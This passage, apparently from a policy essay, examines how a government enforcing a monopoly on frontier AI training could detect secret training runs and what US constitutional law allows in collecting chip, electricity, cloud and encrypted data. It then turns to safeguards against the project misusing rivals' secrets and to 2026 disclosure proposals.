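Combining signals can make a secret site much harder to hide. Suppose that in one year satellite images have a 50% chance of revealing the site, electricity records 40%, and insiders 30%. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, which leaves a 79% chance that at least one reveals it. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

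The 79% chance of discovery is for a full year. If the daily chance stayed the same, a 100-day run would have a 0.21^(100/365), or 65%, chance of escaping, and the agency would discover only 35% of such runs in time. A slower run gives investigators more time, as Rahman notes, but it also needs fewer chips and less power, which makes each day's search less likely to succeed.

Assuming the signals are independent also overstates the chance of detection, because one decision by the violator can weaken several signals at once. A smaller site has less visible cooling equipment, uses less electricity and employs fewer people who might talk. For example, half of violators might build one large site, where the three signals have yearly detection chances of 90%, 70% and 50%, while the other half use smaller sites, where each chance is 10%. The averages are still 50%, 40% and 30%, but the agency would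 find 98.5% of the first group and only 27% of the second, or 63% overall. Even 63% is optimistic, since a sensible violator would choose the smaller site.

The agency can improve its chances by combining signals that respond differently to the same choice. Spreading a run over small sites makes it harder to detect in satellite images and electricity records, but may make it easier to detect through chip counts and increase the number of possible witnesses. One signal can also narrow the search for another. A tip that names a county could turn a hopeless national search of satellite images into a few days' work.

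Combining signals also changes how many innocent sites are flagged. If each of the three signals wrongly flagged 5% of 2,000 innocent sites, and the errors were independent, about 285 sites would get at least one flag. An agency that acted only when two signals flagged the same site would reduce that to about 15, but its chance of finding the secret site within a year would fall from 79% to 35%. It would make more sense to write or call after one flag and send inspectors only after a second.

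### What counts as a rival

For a government that mainly wants to keep its lead, a run that escapes notice matters only if the resulting model comes close to the government's own. The small runs that are most likely to escape are therefore the least likely to threaten its monopoly. A 10^25 run uses a fiftieth of the computing of a 5 × 10^26 run. If better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given model threefold each year, as in an estimate Rahman cites, the smaller run would produce a model about three and a half years behind the larger run's. A 10^26 run would produce one about a year and a half behind. Both gaps would be wider if the government kept enlarging its own runs, or narrower if the violator had better methods.

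A violator that starts from an existing model is an important exception. Companies would still have the frontier models they built before the monopoly began, and further training could improve those with far less computing than training a new one. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit further training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of their limit for new models. A run of that size takes 100 days on 29 H100s, which would fit in four servers. Hardly any of the signals in the table would reveal it, except an employee's tip.

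A government might instead want to keep a particular dangerous capability out of private hands, however far ahead its own model was. There is little agreement on how large a run would produce such a capability. Of the four treaty proposals with FLOP limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, another above 10^25, and two above 10^27. A 100-day run at the highest limit would take 290,000 H100s and about 350 megawatts, while one at the lowest would take 290 H100s and about as much power as a supermarket.

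Whether a dangerous run could escape therefore depends on how fast the amount of computing needed for a given capability falls. If that amount falls threefold a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would move from the middle column of the table to the last in about two years.

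## What firms would have to disclose, and what the law allows

Lowering the legal limit to keep up with better algorithms would also require the government to know more about private companies. A chip count can show whether a firm could have carried out a 10^26 FLOP run. If the limit were 10^23 FLOP, any company with a few servers could break it, and an agency would have to find out what those servers were doing.

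### Eight measures, from the least intrusive to the most

The table ranks the main measures by how much each would reveal about a single firm.

| Measure | Who reports | Who else it affects | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ownership records | Chip makers, dealers and buyers | Universities, hospitals and startups | How fast each firm is growing, and its suppliers |
| Site declarations | Owners of large clusters | Landlords and lawful data centers | Locations that thieves or saboteurs could use |
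| Customer identities and usage | Cloud companies and resellers | Every large customer | Spending, contracts, and individuals' names and payment details |
| Meter data | Electric and gas utilities | Factories and cold stores, and households if there is no minimum load | Working hours, output and, in a home, daily routines |
| Chip telemetry | Cloud companies, or owners for their own chips | Other customers on the same machines | The type of work and how long it lasts |
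| Workload logs | AI companies, through an auditor | Employees and users named in the logs | Research plans, datasets and failed experiments |
| Entry to premises | Inspectors | Other tenants and staff | Layout, security and anything in plain view |
| Code, data or encrypted files | Developers or cloud companies | Everyone who relies on the same encryption | Model parameters, training methods and personal data |

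A ranking by the number of people affected would be different. An agency that asked utilities for every customer's electricity readings would receive data on more than 100 million households, while a search of one developer's code might involve only that developer. Limiting the request to customers with loads of at least 1 megawatt would exclude the households and nearly all small businesses.

The records also reveal more together than they do separately. A competitor who saw a year of a company's chip orders, cloud contracts and electricity use could probably guess when its next model was due. The wording of the agency's request also affects how much a company must reveal. The computing logs that Dean and Larsen propose would name the customer or employee behind each piece of inference, but an agency enforcing a size limit would need only the total for each model unless something looked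 wrong.

### Records that another company holds

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. A court first asks whether the government carried out a search, then whether the search was reasonable. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), officers who intrude on privacy that a person can reasonably expect have carried out a search, even if they never entered a building.

The closest precedent for making cloud companies report large customers is *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The Supreme Court upheld a law that required banks to keep copies of customers' checks and report cash transactions above $10,000. It didn't decide whether depositors could object to the cash reports, and two justices in the majority warned that a much broader reporting duty would raise hard constitutional questions. The threshold was still $10,000 fifty years later, though inflation had cut its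 value by more than four-fifths, so banks were reporting much smaller transactions in real terms. A fixed FLOP threshold would likewise cover more customers as chips got cheaper.

Two years later, in *United States v. Miller*, the Court held that a depositor had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his canceled checks and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to his bank. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine, and it is the main reason Lu expects the government to be able to demand usage records from cloud companies.

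The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that police carried out a search when they got seven days of a suspect's location records from a wireless carrier. The records revealed far more about his life than a bank statement would, and nobody with a cell phone can avoid creating them.

The newest ruling on digital records is the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union had obtained Google's location records for phones near the building. Five justices held that this was a search, even though the police saw only two hours of the defendant's movements and he had switched on Google's tracking service himself. A sixth justice, Neil Gorsuch, would have reached the same result by treating the records as the defendant's own papers or effects.

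It is unclear how much of the third-party doctrine survives *Chatrie*. Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give it "a quiet burial" for information that people share through smartphone apps. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on whether the doctrine still covers digital information. Before *Chatrie*, however, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that people generally can't expect privacy in unprotected Google searches, as William Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes.

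A cloud customer's usage records still resemble Miller's checks more than Chatrie's movements. Chip-hours reveal nothing about anyone's home, doctor or politics. A company that rents 29,000 chips negotiates the contract, and the provider creates the records for its own billing. Corporations also have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals, as the Court said in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950). An agency could therefore probably require reports of chip sales, customer identities and usage without a warrant. The outcome is less certain for an individual researcher who rents a few chips. It is also less certain for telemetry, because customers don't knowingly hand over their chips' temperature and memory readings, which can reveal what kind of work the chips are doing.

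*Chatrie* would also affect how an agency designed its monitoring. The government had argued that a short look at someone's location was not a search, and the Supreme Court refused to make that exception. So an agency that read a customer's files couldn't defend itself by saying it had sampled only a few seconds of work.

The police in *Chatrie* narrowed their search in stages, much as Seferis and Fist would hide each customer's name until that customer's computing looked suspicious. Google first gave the police anonymous records for 19 users, then more detail on nine, and finally the names of three. The majority left the lower court to decide whether the procedure was valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought the second and third steps were unlawful because the officers had chosen whom to examine more closely without a magistrate's approval. A threshold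 written into a statute would leave officials less choice and so avoid much of that problem.

Google has since moved these location records onto users' own devices, and it told the Court that it can no longer answer such requests. Cloud companies could likewise stop collecting telemetry they don't need for billing. A law that depended on telemetry would have to require them to keep it, as the law in *California Bankers* required banks to keep copies of checks.

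### Watching a site from outside

To justify satellite surveillance without a warrant, the government would rely on *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). The Environmental Protection Agency had hired a plane to photograph a 2,000-acre chemical plant in Michigan after the company refused an inspection. The Court held, five to four, that the photography was not a search under the Fourth Amendment. It suggested that the government might need a warrant to use sophisticated equipment that the public couldn't generally get, such as satellite technology. Anyone can now buy detailed satellite images, so an agency could probably use commercial ones without a warrant, but the use of classified satellites would be harder to defend.

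*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) set a stricter rule for homes. Federal agents had aimed a thermal camera at a house because they suspected the owner was growing marijuana under heat lamps, and the Court held that this was a search. Flying a thermal camera over a warehouse looks closer to *Dow Chemical*, although the Court hasn't decided such a case. If the compute limit were very low, a violator might use a house. The 29 H100s needed for a run of 10^23 FLOP draw about 35 kilowatts, which a large home's electricity supply can carry. Agents would need a warrant to point a thermal camera at the house.

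In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the main decision on smart meters, a federal appeals court considered an Illinois city's practice of recording each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court called this a search, but a reasonable one, because the city collected the data to run its electricity system, not to prosecute anyone. It warned that shorter intervals or easier access for the police could change the result.

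An agency enforcing a monopoly would be looking for violations of the law, and the method Kimpson and colleagues developed to recognize training runs requires at least two readings a second, or 1,800 for each one that Naperville took. Both facts would count against the agency under the court's reasoning. But a data center's electricity use doesn't show when anyone sleeps or goes on holiday. A request for ordinary billing data on large commercial customers would probably be lawful. Whether the agency could install its own fast meter without a warrant is much less certain, and it would usually have to enter the site to do so.

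### Going inside

*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) began when the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho refused to admit a federal workplace-safety inspector. The Court held that the inspector needed a warrant, but that the agency could get one by showing it had chosen the business under a neutral plan, without showing that the business had probably broken the law. A random draw from a register of data centers should qualify. The magistrate can issue the warrant without telling the owner, so inspectors could still arrive before anyone had time to move the chips.

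Congress can allow inspections without a warrant in closely regulated industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court said it had recognized only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards) and refused to add hotels. Data centers have no long history of close regulation, though the government could argue that an illegal model endangers the public as an unsafe mine does. Congress would take a considerable risk for little gain by relying on this exception, because the warrants described in *Barlow's* are easy to get.

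*Patel* also affects customer lists and workload logs. Los Angeles had made it a crime for a hotel to refuse to show its guest register to the police on demand. The Court said an owner must be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty, though it didn't object to making hotels keep registers. An AI company could use the same right to delay an inspection of its logs. The Court noted that police who feared tampering could guard a register until the hearing, and an agency could similarly seal a copy of the logs. But training could continue during the delay, and in one week 29,000 H100s would complete another 7% of a 10^26 FLOP run.

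An agency would generally need an ordinary warrant based on probable cause to search a particular company for evidence of a crime. The Supreme Court describes probable cause as a "fair probability" of finding such evidence and has refused to turn that into a number, but false-alarm calculations are still relevant. If five of 1,000 workloads were forbidden runs, about 14% of the flags from Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would be correct, which a magistrate might find too weak. Suppose a second check, such as a search for missing chips, caught 90% of violators and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else. If the two checks made independent errors, about 75% of the workloads that both flagged would be forbidden runs.

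An invalid warrant might not ruin a prosecution, because courts can admit evidence that officers gathered under it in good faith. NC Criminal Law predicts that this good-faith exception will defeat Chatrie's attempt to exclude the location records. The exception would help less if an agency had decided that it didn't need a warrant. Procedural objections can also stop an agency without a constitutional ruling, as they did with the 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners.

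### Lu's argument about encryption

Lu worries most about the last row of the table. She argues that the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply when a cloud company searches a customer's files for its own reasons, but does apply when the company searches mainly to help the government, because it is then acting as the government's agent. Lu compares this with the law on images of child sexual abuse. Platforms must report such images if they find them but don't have to look for them, so several appeals courts have treated the platforms' searches as private. The 2024 cloud rule was similar in that it covered only training that a provider knew about. A law that ordered providers to examine customers' models would probably make them government agents.

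Lu then argues that customers can reasonably expect encrypted files to remain private, much as they can with a locked briefcase. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a code or a foreign language, which has never prevented the government from translating what it obtains. His critics reply that anyone can learn a language, but only someone with the key can read an encrypted file. *Chatrie*, which came after Lu's article, supports her view. The majority listed emails and documents among the materials that users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them.

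Providers might try to get customers' consent through their terms of service, but courts disagree on whether that works. One held that a customer had consented to Microsoft's scanning of his files by accepting its terms, while another held that an email company's right of access didn't end its customers' privacy. Lu found that none of the three largest cloud companies' policies explicitly announced monitoring for law enforcement. Congress could require every provider to include such a clause, but it would then be hard to argue that customers with no alternative had consented.

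The First Amendment argument concerns the cloud companies' own rights. The government can usually make a business disclose uncontroversial facts that are not too burdensome to report. A customer's chip-hours would qualify, but an opinion on whether a model could be dangerous might not. Lu thinks an order to write decryption software would intrude even more on the companies' speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and the order would force companies that promise privacy to create something that contradicts their promise. The government would have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu doubts that it could, because a general backdoor would affect every customer.

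This second argument seems weaker than the first. The Ninth Circuit withdrew its best-known opinion on code as speech, and the cases Lu cites on encryption software were about academics who wanted to share their work. Many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool mostly performs a function. Congress could also avoid ordering anyone to write code. For example, it could bar providers from renting out more than a certain number of chips under confidential computing unless the customer proved the size of its training runs.

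Most of the measures in the table, including chip counts, site declarations, meter readings and usage totals, don't require access to customers' encrypted content. Lu herself recommends chips that report how much computing they have done and where. Her objection applies only when those measures can't establish whether a firm is conducting an unauthorized training run, as with a large chatbot company.

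Even then, the agency could get a warrant and serve it on the customer, who has the key, so it wouldn't need a backdoor. A corporation can't refuse to hand over its records on the ground that they would incriminate it, and a court could punish it for disobeying. In the meantime, the provider could freeze the account. A backdoor would help only if the agency wanted to search in secret or if the customer destroyed the key, and neither seems a good enough reason to make everyone else's data less secure.

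An automated flag would not replace the warrant. Appeals courts disagree on whether officers may open a file without a warrant when a company's software has flagged it as an abuse image but no employee has seen it. Two courts have said no, and two have said yes because opening the file only confirmed what the software had already found. Unlike a match with a known image, a telemetry flag suggests that a chip is training a model but reveals nothing about the code or data, so an official who opened those files would learn much more.

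### A government that inspects its rivals

Under a state monopoly, the agency's inspections could also help the government's own project. The least intrusive measures would help it little, since knowing that a company owns 50,000 chips doesn't make anyone better at training models. Workload logs would be more valuable because they show which experiments a company repeated and which it abandoned. Code would reveal the methods themselves. A borrowed method that cut computing by a tenth would save the project about $70 million, at rental prices, on each run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

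Private contractors might benefit too. The Manhattan Project relied on companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide to build and run its plants, and an AI project would probably hire engineers or rent data centers from today's AI and cloud companies. A company that had lost the right to build frontier models might then find a competitor's employees working beside the officials who read its reports.

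The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict. It made nuclear weapons, and from 1954 it promoted private nuclear power while regulating its safety. Congress split the commission in 1974, partly because critics doubted that one agency could both promote an industry and police it.

Existing law offers firms some protection. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year. The Defense Production Act, on which the Commerce Department based its 2024 surveys, generally bars the government from releasing confidential answers. But the president can release them after finding that secrecy would be contrary to the interest of the national defense, and a president running an AI project might well make that finding.

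Companies might also seek compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. If the government promises to keep a company's data confidential and then uses it to help a competitor, it may have to pay. But the Court rejected the claim for data that Monsanto submitted after a new law announced how the government would use it. Congress might therefore avoid paying by announcing the reuse in advance. The comparison isn't exact, because Monsanto got permission to sell pesticides in return for its data, whereas a company reporting under a ban would get nothing.

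### Safeguards and what they leave open

The most direct remedy is to give the data to an independent custodian that isn't competing with the companies. It could receive their reports, add up the computing, and tell the enforcement agency only which firms had exceeded the limit. The confidential testing equipment that Baker and colleagues propose could support this arrangement, especially if both sides had vetted it. Companies would still have to trust whoever appointed the custodian. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president, so the president might control both a custodian inside the executive branch and the government's own project. A private auditor would be further from the president but would want to keep its government contracts. Either custodian would also hold many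 companies' secrets in one place, which would attract foreign spies.

High thresholds would protect bystanders. Baker and colleagues limit their system to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out almost every university and small business. Such thresholds would not protect the government's closest rivals, which would be above any useful threshold, and they would protect fewer bystanders each time Congress lowered them.

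The law could bar the project from receiving inspection data and bar other agencies from using the data for tax or immigration purposes. It could also require a record of everyone who opened a file, and make inspectors wait a year or two before joining the project or a competitor, though they would still remember what they had seen. Demand for data tends to grow once people know the data exists. According to the Supreme Court, Google received its first warrant for phones near a crime scene in 2016, 982 such warrants in 2018, and more than 11,000 in 2020. Congress could also lift the limits later. In 1942 it suspended the confidentiality of census answers for the duration of the war.

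Whistleblower protection should cover the agency's own staff as well as private companies' employees, because officials would be the first to know if inspection data reached the government's project. Baker and colleagues favor narrow whistleblower programs that keep reports out of public view. Federal law already protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime. That makes it easier to report a forbidden run, but it also allows trade secrets to reach the government without an inspection. An official with classified information would find it harder to report misuse, since the people entitled to hear the complaint might work for the president who wanted the project to succeed.

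### The disclosure proposals of 2026

Other proposals made in 2026 would require much less of companies. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found good evidence that this automation was advancing quickly but was less certain how dangerous it would be. Its paper, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), makes 23 recommendations intended to be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be small.

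The summary of that report, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, lists five types of information that companies should disclose:

- the science behind general AI progress;
- how well AI systems can do particular research tasks;
- how far each company has automated its research;
- how it manages the risks, and what incidents it has had;
- the documents that describe how its models should behave.

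Fist and colleagues generally want companies to disclose to the public, not just to the government. They think the leading American and Chinese companies already know most of the technical measurements, so publishing them would reveal little, though they accept that some breakthroughs should stay private. They would keep disclosure of the first three types voluntary and have Congress legislate only on risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents about model behavior.

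Two bills would require some of this disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make developers send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would cover certain internal models that had shown, without prompting, that they could substantially speed up AI research.

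The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a stricter proposal in October. It would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, to give the federal government a closer view of that work, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The third item on the Institute for Progress's list is similar, but the institute would leave it to companies' discretion. OpenAI also favors a legal duty, saying that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress toward AI that improves itself. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, voluntary disclosure has produced little so far, and the available information is patchy and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

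Neither proposal would do much to help find a firm determined to hide, because both depend on known developers reporting honestly. The two bills could be more useful, since they cover models used only inside a company. A secret rival to the government's model might never have a customer, and an employee who knew about it could point to a specific missing report.

Fist and colleagues also say that policy should avoid creating a regulator that someone could easily misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. A state monopoly would concentrate power in one government project, which would then hold most of the information about frontier AI that the public now lacks. Congress would have to decide whether that project owed the public the same reports as a private company.
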